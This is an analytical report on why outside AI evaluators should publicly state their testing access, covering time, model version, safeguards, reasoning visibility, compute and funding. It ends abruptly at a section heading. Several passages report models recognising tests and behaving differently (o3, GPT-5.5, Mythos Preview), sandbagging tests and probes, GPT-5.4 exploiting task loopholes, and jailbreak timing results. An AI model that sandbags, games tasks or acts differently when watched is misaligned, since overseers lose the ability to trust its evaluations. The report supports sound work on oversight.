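# Evaluators' public statements of their access as a check on AI developers' testing claims

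## What are outside testers being asked to state, and why?

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often bring in outside organisations, called evaluators, to test a model before its public release. Some evaluators are private, like METR and Apollo Research, and others are government bodies, like the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An access statement is an evaluator's public account of how long it had to test a model, which version it was given, and what it could do with that version. Some campaigners call this evaluator attestation.

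If a developer announces only that outside experts tested its new model, a reader can check almost nothing. The announcement doesn't name anyone the reader could ask, and without dates, the testing could have happened a month before release or a week after. A named evaluator might instead write that it had six working days with a near-final version, could send it questions and read the answers, and could not see its internal reasoning. The reader can then compare the six days with the release date and with the time evaluators had with other models. They can also compare the version tested with the version on sale, and work out which kinds of test were impossible. They still have to take the evaluator's word for the six days, but the claim is specific enough that the developer, who knows the true figure, can publicly object if it is wrong.

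Most of what the public learns about outside testing comes from system cards (also called model cards), which developers publish with a model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. These cards vary greatly in detail. In August 2025, TIME reported that Google's April update to its Gemini 2.5 Pro card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. More is public about the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with the model.

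Time is short because pre-deployment testing has to fit in before a release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes the practice as making sure that a model is safe, and the developer's security good enough, before the model is released to the public. METR thinks this is not an adequate way to manage the risk. The developer may still be adjusting the model while the evaluator works. The evaluator gets a checkpoint, a saved version from some point in training, which may differ from the version customers later use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal from May 2026, would have developers submit a checkpoint at least a week before release, but acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that the checkpoint closely matches the released model.

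An evaluator's access to a model can be described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the activity inside the model as it runs.

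Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues say a black-box evaluator may sometimes see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, classes this as grey-box access. The papers also differ over helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests and so show more of their underlying ability. Charnock and colleagues allow for them under black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put them in a separate category, "outside-the-box". An evaluator who read the reasoning of a helpful-only model would therefore have black-box access under the first scheme and something well beyond it under the second. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by listing what they were able to do.

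### Why the developer's own account is weak evidence

The developer chooses the evaluator, has more power to set the terms, and writes the summary that most people read. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the evaluator Transluce, report that evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts, negotiated case by case, which cover the scope of the test, the access and the right to publish. The public rarely sees those terms. Developers take part voluntarily, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. System cards frequently mention outside evaluators only in general terms. With Google DeepMind, they add, outsiders typically cannot tell whether the unnamed organisations are even free to discuss their work.

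A developer can truthfully report that an evaluator found no dangerous ability, while leaving out that the evaluator had three days and a version of the model that refused half the questions. Those details matter because failing to find an ability in a short search is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly complains that developers' in-house tests don't get models to show their full ability, and that developers don't share enough for outsiders to tell how bad the shortfall is.

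Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements, which the company prepares and somebody else verifies. The comparison fits an access statement only loosely, because an auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, while an evaluator that publishes its access conditions confirms only the part of the system card about itself. That is much less than an audit covers, but it is the one part of the card the evaluator knows first-hand.

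The argument so far is that developers have the opportunity and incentive to misdescribe outside testing. Brundage and colleagues don't establish that this happens regularly, and in one early and well-known case the developer itself stated the limits of the testing. Because the contracts are confidential, their account relies partly on their own experience, and several of them work for organisations that would gain from better terms.

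### From GPT-4 to the letter to Google DeepMind

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. It wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. In preliminary experiments, the program was ineffective at these tasks.

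OpenAI listed limits of the testing beside that result in the system card within its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ARC had several early versions of the model but not the final one. It could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance on the tasks in the test. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving problems, two areas where weakness had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model's risky abilities. The list covers which version was tested and how deep the access went, but not how many days ARC had.

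ARC Evals returned to the question after GPT-4's release. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran AI agents on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. GPT-4 as launched completed a few tasks that the pre-release version had not, which they offered as a possible example of fine-tuning making a model more capable. The comparison is loose because they also had to adapt the early version's supporting program to a shorter limit on text, so the agents differed in more than their training. Still, a statement that ARC had tested "GPT-4", without specifying the version, would have hidden a real difference between the two.

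In May 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that many people in AI safety mistakenly believed METR had ongoing relationships with developers that gave it access to models before release. According to the post, METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Stein-Perlman found only one recent case of a developer giving an evaluator access before release, Google DeepMind's sharing with UK AISI, and called it minimal because the model still had its safety training and the evaluators could not fine-tune it. The count relies on public information, so it could have missed private arrangements. Outsiders could not have checked whether it did, because the evaluators themselves had said so little publicly about their access.

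Stein-Perlman also distinguished two activities that could both be described as "tested by outside experts". In external red-teaming, a developer shares the model with several people who know a dangerous subject, such as bioengineering, and each probes it freely for about ten hours. In an external model evaluation, a team that specialises in drawing out a model's abilities runs a set of tests that it may have spent about 10,000 hours building. The figures are rough, but the gap is so large that readers can learn very little about the testing from the fact that experts were involved.

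At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to disclose "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. When Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, the company's statement did not address the question. The campaign group PauseAI raised this in its material for a protest that June and in an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, published on 29 August. PauseAI's page lists 63 parliamentarians as signatories of the letter; press reports counted 60.

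PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) makes three demands. Two are for a definition of "deployment" that covers any publicly accessible model and a timetable for publishing safety reports. The other asks the company to clarify, for each release, "which government agencies and independent third-parties are involved in testing", and to give "the exact timelines". Exact timelines would show how many days the evaluators had. But the letter does not mention the model version or the type of access, and it addresses the company rather than the evaluators. Google could have met the demand in full with a paragraph of its own, which would still have left readers with only the developer's word.

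Google DeepMind responded through the press. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quoted a spokesperson who described safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", as part of the company's development process and said Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The company also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers to TIME, and added that UK AISI had received the model only after its release. Neither article reports how long any evaluator had access. Someone who read only the quoted statement could easily have assumed that the government's testers saw the model before the public did. Including the date UK AISI received it would have corrected that assumption.

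### Disclosing access and widening it

Evaluators and researchers, as well as campaigners, are now pressing for better disclosure. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and other organisations founded in December 2025, has issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want a shared vocabulary so that evaluators, companies and policymakers mean the same thing when they describe access. Brundage and colleagues want a standard format for public reports, with reasons given for anything blacked out.

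Most of these people also want evaluators to get more access, a separate demand that is easily confused with the first. Stein-Perlman's post mainly asks for wider access, meaning a version without safety filters or refusal training and, ideally, permission to fine-tune. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers give evaluators helpful-only access before release and let them publish their results. Later requests go further, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should see what its senior staff see. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access".

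An access statement only requires evaluators to describe the access they had, however limited. An evaluator who had two days of black-box access to an early checkpoint can fully meet this requirement by saying so, while one who spent months inside a company under a contract that forbade any description of the arrangement could not meet it at all.

Disclosing testers' access also seems to burden a developer less than widening it. Charnock and colleagues list the problems wider access can cause: trade secrets or security-critical details might leak, staff must spend time setting up safeguards and supervising the work, and the testing might interfere with the release schedule. They think developers can probably manage these problems, but a developer can still cite them in good faith as a reason to refuse. The same problems seem less likely to arise from a sentence, published after release, that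 gives the number of days and the type of access. Such a sentence might embarrass the company, but it would rarely help a competitor or a thief.

Disclosure on these terms would let readers discount a test result by a sensible amount and would add facts to the argument about wider access, though it would not improve the test itself. One could object that this asks too little of developers. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators still get days rather than weeks, and a developer could keep granting two days indefinitely as long as the limit was disclosed. But the argument about wider access already lacks facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and when the company announced its pilot programme in November 2026, many safety researchers told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*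 (2026), that it fell far short of the promise. The evaluators in the programme are best placed to say what access they actually received.

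## What would a complete access statement contain?

In its letter, PauseAI asked Google DeepMind only who had tested a model and when. An evaluator describing its own access would need to cover more, and ten items seem worth asking for: the dates, the model version, whether safeguards were on, whether the evaluator had a helpful-only model, whether it could read the model's reasoning, what the developer told it, how much computing power it could use, who paid, who could change the report, and which requests the developer refused.

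### The ten items and the mistakes they prevent

The dates should include the first and last day of access and the number of working days between them. A reader who sees only "pre-deployment testing" may picture a month of work. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Dates can also be missing for testing outside the companies' own programmes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's part in a joint international exercise on AI agents and notes that neither the length of Kenya's access nor the terms for renewing it are in the public record.

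A product name can cover several checkpoints, as GPT-4's did. A reader who assumes that the evaluator tested the model on sale may underestimate that model if it improved after the test. The statement should therefore identify the checkpoint, its tools and its settings, and specify whether the developer changed it afterwards. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) also advises evaluators to specify the configuration they tested. The evaluator usually has to take the developer's word on whether a checkpoint is the final one.

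Safeguards come in two layers, which a developer can remove separately. Filters outside the model screen prompts and answers, while refusal training changes how the model itself responds. A helpful-only model lacks the refusal training but may still sit behind the filters. Readers who don't know which layers were in place can underestimate or overestimate the danger. If a model scores badly on questions about pathogens because it refused to answer, they may conclude that it knows little about pathogens. If an evaluator gets dangerous answers from a model with both layers removed, they may conclude that any customer could do the same.

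Access to the model's reasoning can change what a good result means. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might block its release or cause the developer to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. Apollo could also read its reasoning, and in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. An evaluator without the reasoning would have reported the same good behaviour and missed this reason for caution. If a report doesn't mention the model's reasoning, readers can't tell whether the evaluator read it and found nothing or never saw it.

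Developers also give evaluators information that isn't public. Charnock and colleagues sort it into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. Some of it comes as a developer attestation, a formal confirmation that a fact is true. For example, OpenAI attested for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An access statement should separate what the evaluator measured from what the developer told it, so that readers don't mistake the developer's claims for the evaluator's findings.

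The computing budget limits how long a model can work on a task and how many attempts it gets. It is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI cites a test on a simulated computer network in which UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Anyone who saw only the score from the smaller budget could have mistaken it for the model's limit. Rate limits, which cap how quickly an evaluator can send requests, can have a similar effect because they may allow too few attempts for a reliable estimate.

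The last three items concern the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Readers who don't know who paid may take a commissioned assessment for an unsolicited one. If they don't know that the developer could edit or redact the report, they can't allow for what it may have removed. A list of the requests the developer refused would let them distinguish limits the developer imposed from gaps in the evaluator's own plan. For example, an evaluator that was refused a helpful-only model may publish the same results as one that never asked for it.

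### AEF-1, and how SecureBio applies it

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard is titled *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce, which chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist that the forum published on 4 December 2025. Conrad Stosz is listed first among its 26 authors, who also include Christopher Painter of METR and Seth Donoughe and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks.

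AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, so how much access is sufficient depends on the question. An evaluator checking whether a model will explain a dangerous procedure may only need to send it prompts, while one checking whether customers could retrain it to do so would need to retrain it. AEF-1 recommends fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. It also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's existing test results and known vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues criticize the standard for not specifying when each kind of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator could therefore agree that very little access was sufficient.

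SecureBio helped develop AEF-1 and has adopted it. Its page of assessment principles describes its practices under five of the standard's headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its findings and gives developers no control over its research. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

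SecureBio's disclosure rules cover most of the ten items. Each public report gives the model configurations SecureBio could use, the period of access, the tools and settings, and the funding or lack of it. If SecureBio believes its access was too limited to assess some aspect of the model properly, it says so in the report and describes the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. As long as SecureBio keeps to this rule, readers can infer from a report without such a warning that SecureBio thought its access was adequate. The rule's weakness is that SecureBio itself decides whether its access was adequate.

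SecureBio does not promise to list refused requests, but readers can sometimes infer them. It asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and it discloses which versions it had. If a report lists only versions with safeguards, the developer probably refused that request. Readers can infer this only because SecureBio published its standing request. An evaluator with no such policy would have to report the refusal directly.

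Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, doubts that AEF-1 secures independence at all and objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also has evaluators disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar control by one, and it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator could therefore truthfully say in its access statement that a charity had paid for its work, without disclosing that the charity's main donor owned shares in the developer. To close that gap, the statement's funding item would have to cover donors' financial interests as well as the funder's name.

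Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 cannot address the influence of an evaluator's hope for future access on its present findings. No list of disclosures could remove that influence, but knowing how often an evaluator has worked with a developer might help readers judge its strength.

In a later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum also calls on evaluators who work inside developers to be transparent about the nature of their access and the broader terms of the evaluation, and on companies to help them do so.

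### Can a single label replace the list?

Ten items are a lot to read, and Charnock and colleagues offer three access levels as a shorthand. Each level specifies how deeply an evaluator can access the model, how much information they receive and how much time they have.

Charnock and colleagues describe Access Level 1 (AL1) as black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can query checkpoints and helpful-only versions of the model, read its reasoning and turn off the filters. The developer supplies the system prompt, a list of the model's tools and permissions, an outline of the training data, and assertions about its own test results, which can be as brief as yes or no. The evaluator has at least 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues think this level suits minor updates and low-risk models.

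AL2 adds grey-box access, which here includes fine-tuning the model on the evaluator's own data and changing how it picks its next word. The developer also describes its internal testing methods in detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and think developers could provide it now.

At AL3 the evaluator gets white-box access, more than 20 working days, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and the developer's full internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and no developer that had allowed more than 20 working days. Their survey dates from January 2026 and covers only public information, so private arrangements could have gone further.

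The levels work better as targets for developers than as labels for the access evaluators received. Even the lowest, AL1, requires 20 working days, in line with the EU's code of practice. The outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much shorter, so it falls below AL1 whatever else the evaluators could do, and the scheme's only term for that is "no access". Charnock and colleagues also accept that a developer may offer different levels on different dimensions. An evaluator might have fine-tuning rights from AL2, almost no internal information, and five days. A list of those items would describe the arrangement more accurately than any single label and would take only a few more lines.

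AL1 is supposed to involve minimal information, but its list includes the safety filters' design and performance figures, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. If an evaluator reported "AL1", careful readers might not know which definition it meant.

### What developers' own guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) is a reporting standard for developers. It asks them to disclose in their model reports what their tests of dangerous capabilities measure, how they ran those tests, and how the results informed their decisions. The first version concentrates on chemical and biological benchmarks. Five of its eight authors also worked on AEF-1, so the two standards' agreement that disclosure is valuable is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. The standards have different purposes, however.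 A developer that followed STREAM closely would give readers a much better account of its tests, but it would still be the developer's own account.

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is aimed at outside evaluations. It recommends that reports cover six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim that the evaluation supports, such as an estimate of the model's full ability or a comparison between models
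- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards
- the budget
- the methods of elicitation, meaning the work of getting the model to show its full ability
- the checks for anything that could distort the result

OpenAI asks for more than SecureBio's page does on some of these points. OpenAI's budget item covers tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost. It also asks evaluators to explain their choice of harness, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task, because a poor harness can hide an ability. Evaluators should also report how many samples were spoiled by refusals and how many apparent successes came from cheating. When METR excluded runs in which GPT-5.4 had exploited loopholes in the tasks, its estimate of how long a task the model could handle fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

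The list omits the dates of access, the information the developer supplied, the funding, the right to edit the report, any refused requests, and how the tested version relates to the released one. These omissions may be innocent, because OpenAI wrote the playbook to help people interpret scores, and a score depends more directly on a harness than on a contract. But most of the missing items would describe how the developer treated the evaluator. An evaluator could follow the playbook fully without revealing that it had three days of access, or that the developer's lawyers had approved the text.

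The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, asks for less. Its 2025 report on third-party assessments mainly describes its members' practices and does not set a standard. The report favours clear documentation of methods and openness about limitations, but does not list access conditions to disclose. It uses "appropriate access" to mean giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, while protecting training data and model weights. For evaluators who bring their own tests, it suggests that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training may help. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only versions in their lowest level.

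The developers have reason to be cautious, since an evaluator with a helpful-only model has a tool that criminals would want. But if access varies case by case, readers need a statement for each case even more. They can't tell what access an evaluator had just from knowing that a member of the forum gave it appropriate access.

### A worked example

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, contains one of the more detailed public accounts of an evaluator's access. METR assessed whether the model, or further development over the next six months, could greatly speed up AI research or let an AI system sustain itself outside human control, and judged both unlikely. The table compares the report with the ten items.

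| Item | Mark | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and working days | Stated | Two weeks in total, with a dated log from 4 to 14 November that spans nine weekdays |
| Version and relation to release | Partly stated | Two checkpoints, the second of which OpenAI called final; a possible bug, with no explanation of what it was |
| Safeguards on or off | Absent | Nothing on filters |
| Helpful-only access | Absent | Nothing |
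| Visibility of reasoning | Stated | Visible from 5 November; METR analysed 81 transcripts |
| Internal information | Partly stated | A summary of OpenAI's attestations, with some details confidential |
| Computing budget and rate limits | Partly stated | 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task; nothing on rate limits |
| Funding | Absent | Nothing |
| Right to edit or redact | Stated | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text |
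| Requests refused | Absent | Nothing |

A dated log of access is more useful than the total time. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that it should treat the second as final. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Except where the report clearly refers to the early checkpoint, its results date from after that notice. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on 14 November, so the main results in that draft came from three days of testing at most. "Two weeks" is accurate but would lead most readers to overestimate the time behind those results. Readers can also work out from the log that METR had already tried the tests on earlier checkpoints, which made the three days more useful than if it had been starting from scratch.

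A bare "yes" under the reasoning item would also have suggested a more thorough search than METR made. METR could read the model's reasoning, but the 81 transcripts were a limited sample from two checkpoints. It found no sign of sandbagging in them, but drew no confident conclusion from that. It hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations.

METR reported its computing budget and also that extra tokens made only a modest difference after about 5 million per attempt. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the budget didn't limit the model's performance. UK AISI's result was still rising at 100 million tokens, so its budget may have limited the model.

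METR's conclusion also rests partly on OpenAI's attestations. OpenAI asserted, among other things, that it had not trained the model in a way that directly pushed it to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR said it had not verified these statements and had assumed they were true. For METR's assumption about how quickly the models might improve, the public summary discloses only that OpenAI shared confidential information, so the item is incomplete but readers can see where the gap is.

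Some of the missing items matter more than others here. Most of METR's tests were software tasks, which a model has little reason to refuse, and OpenAI attested that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. Readers therefore probably lost little from the missing details about safeguards and helpful-only access. In a report on biological weapons, the same omissions would make a low score very hard to interpret. The lack of information about funding is harder to excuse, since one sentence would have settled whether OpenAI paid for the work or supplied free use of the model.

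On 5 November METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model and the company, and on 10 November it received answers to "the most critical portions". The report does not mention refused requests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI later answered the remaining questions, declined to, or ran out of time before publication.

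## How much do access conditions change what a test finds?

An access statement is useful only if the conditions it describes could have changed the result. When an evaluator looks for a dangerous ability and finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the test's detection rate, meaning how often the test would find the ability in a model that has it. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this rate matters.

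Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new models have some dangerous ability and that the test never raises a false alarm. With a detection rate of 30%, evaluators miss 70 of the 100 dangerous models. The 900 harmless models also pass, so 70 of the 970 models with a clean result are dangerous, or 7.2%. With a detection rate of 80%, evaluators miss only 20 dangerous models, and the share falls to 20 in 920, or 2.2%. If p is the chance that a model has the ability before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

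A reader told only that "outsiders found nothing" can't tell whether 7.2% or 2.2% applies. Someone who thought the two detection rates equally likely would estimate 4.8%, which is too low for the weaker test and more than double the right figure for the stronger one. The gap is wider when the starting chance is higher. If it were 50%, a clean result would leave a 41% chance after the weaker test and a 17% chance after the stronger one.

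An access statement can list conditions that raise or lower the detection rate, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them. It can't provide the rate itself, which evaluators can usually only guess at.

### Time

Some of the clearest figures on how testing time affects results come from attempts to get past models' safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert tested each for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across a range of harmful requests, and used it to get answers about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes with the earlier model, using a vulnerability that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack with the later one. An evaluator who stopped after an afternoon could have truthfully reported that the later model's safeguards held.

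These figures compare two models, so they don't measure how the result for a single model changes with time. Seven hours is also only about one working day, so even the few days that outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been enough for an attack like this if they had nothing else to do. The time needed also varies with the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The number of days an evaluator had is therefore more informative if readers also know how the evaluator divided them between subjects.

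Evaluators also need time to get a model to perform at its best. UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model, including the tool for running commands, the system prompts and the structure that kept the model on track during long tasks. They then tested the same model with the old and new software, allowing 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It scored nearly 10 percentage points higher on a set of cyber tasks with the new software. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the report is unclear about whether the scored tasks were separate from those used for tuning.

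Two weeks is more than many evaluators get for all their work on a model. An evaluator with five days would probably have published the lower score, or one between the two. The improved software also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised version needed, so time spent on elicitation can partly make up for a small computing budget.

### Model version

Few direct comparisons of an early checkpoint with the released model exist. Apart from the few tasks that only the launched version of GPT-4 completed, the best numbers concern two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it isn't clear how either relates to what customers used. UK AISI ran both on The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into). The newer checkpoint completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the earlier one in 3 of 10, according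 to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The difference on The Last Ones is weak evidence because each checkpoint had only 10 attempts. Two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because even one success shows that a model can do the task. An evaluator with only the earlier checkpoint would have had no such success to report, and readers could have concluded that "Claude Mythos Preview" could not attack an industrial system.

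Developers also change a model's safeguards between testing and release. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards as they were before those updates.

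Two teams tested different versions of GPT-5.6 and reported results that look contradictory. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card states that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all its attacks and that it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks reported to it before the launch, so FAR.AI may well have faced stronger safeguards. The teams also used different methods, and nobody has measured how much of the difference came from the version and how much from the testers.

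### Depth of access and evaluation awareness

More days and more attempts may not help if a model can tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real could pass any number of tests that it recognised.

A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it suspects it is being tested, as GPT-5.5 did in Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, and an evaluator who can read the reasoning will see this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) argues that reading the reasoning is no longer enough, because a model can also recognise a test without putting it into words. Evaluators would have to examine the model's internal activity to detect that.

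Apollo's best evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from two experiments it ran with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning partway through a task and measured how often the model then took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiments started from different rates, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable, but in both, o3 took covert actions less often when its reasoning included this speculation. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the result is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

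The evidence on models' unspoken awareness of being tested comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Anthropic used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise a particular pattern in a model's internal activity, and a tool that turns this activity into text. In Mythos Preview it found signs of unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in its reasoning. An evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of it. Another Anthropic analysis, using a different method of turning internal activity into text, found such signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

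These figures don't support Apollo's conclusion that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. At a rate of 6.5%, the large majority of cases showed no detected awareness, and a model that notices a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which standard black-box access doesn't include, but not access to the model's internal activity. The case for full white-box access therefore rests mainly on Anthropic's measurements, which outsiders would need white-box access to repeat. Apollo specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

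White-box methods can fail too. UK AISI compared probes with monitors that read only a model's output and reasoning, testing how well each detected sandbagging in models told to sandbag. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model doing a more complex task with outside tools, both lost accuracy. UK AISI had not yet seen a model sandbag during testing without being told to, but its report covers models released up to October 2025, so this is only modest reassurance about newer ones.

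Apollo wants evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, the ability to fine-tune it, and a version with reduced safeguards. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get an equivalent method. An evaluator without this access could still report that a model behaved well, but readers would need to know that the evaluator could not check whether the model had silently recognised the test.

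### Computing budget

Computing budget is the best measured of the four conditions. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models with large budgets on cyber security, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, and tracked how their scores changed as they used more tokens. It summarised the results on narrow cyber tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

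A limit of 2.5 million tokens is realistic. AISI used it in February 2026 to estimate that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A later study found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens. Someone relying on the lower limit would have underestimated both what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

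Long tasks are the first to hit a token limit. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator had used that range with a limit of 10 million, its detection rate would have been zero on this evidence. In the invented example, a clean result would then have left the chance of danger unchanged at 10%.

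A reader who knows the budget can therefore roughly estimate the longest task the test could have shown the model completing. The estimate is rough because the relationship between budget and task length is based only on cyber and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

A token budget that was generous for one generation of models may be too small for the next. When UK AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models much larger budgets than usual, older and newer models both improved substantially, but the newer ones made better use of the extra tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a separate UK AISI study of seven models on two cyber ranges, found that performance did not level off as token budgets grew within the range tested.

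The benefit of more tokens depends on the task. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. Omitting the token budget from a report therefore probably matters little for medical questions, but it could make a low score on hacking tasks almost meaningless.

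### GPT-6.2 Astra and the Zero Energy test

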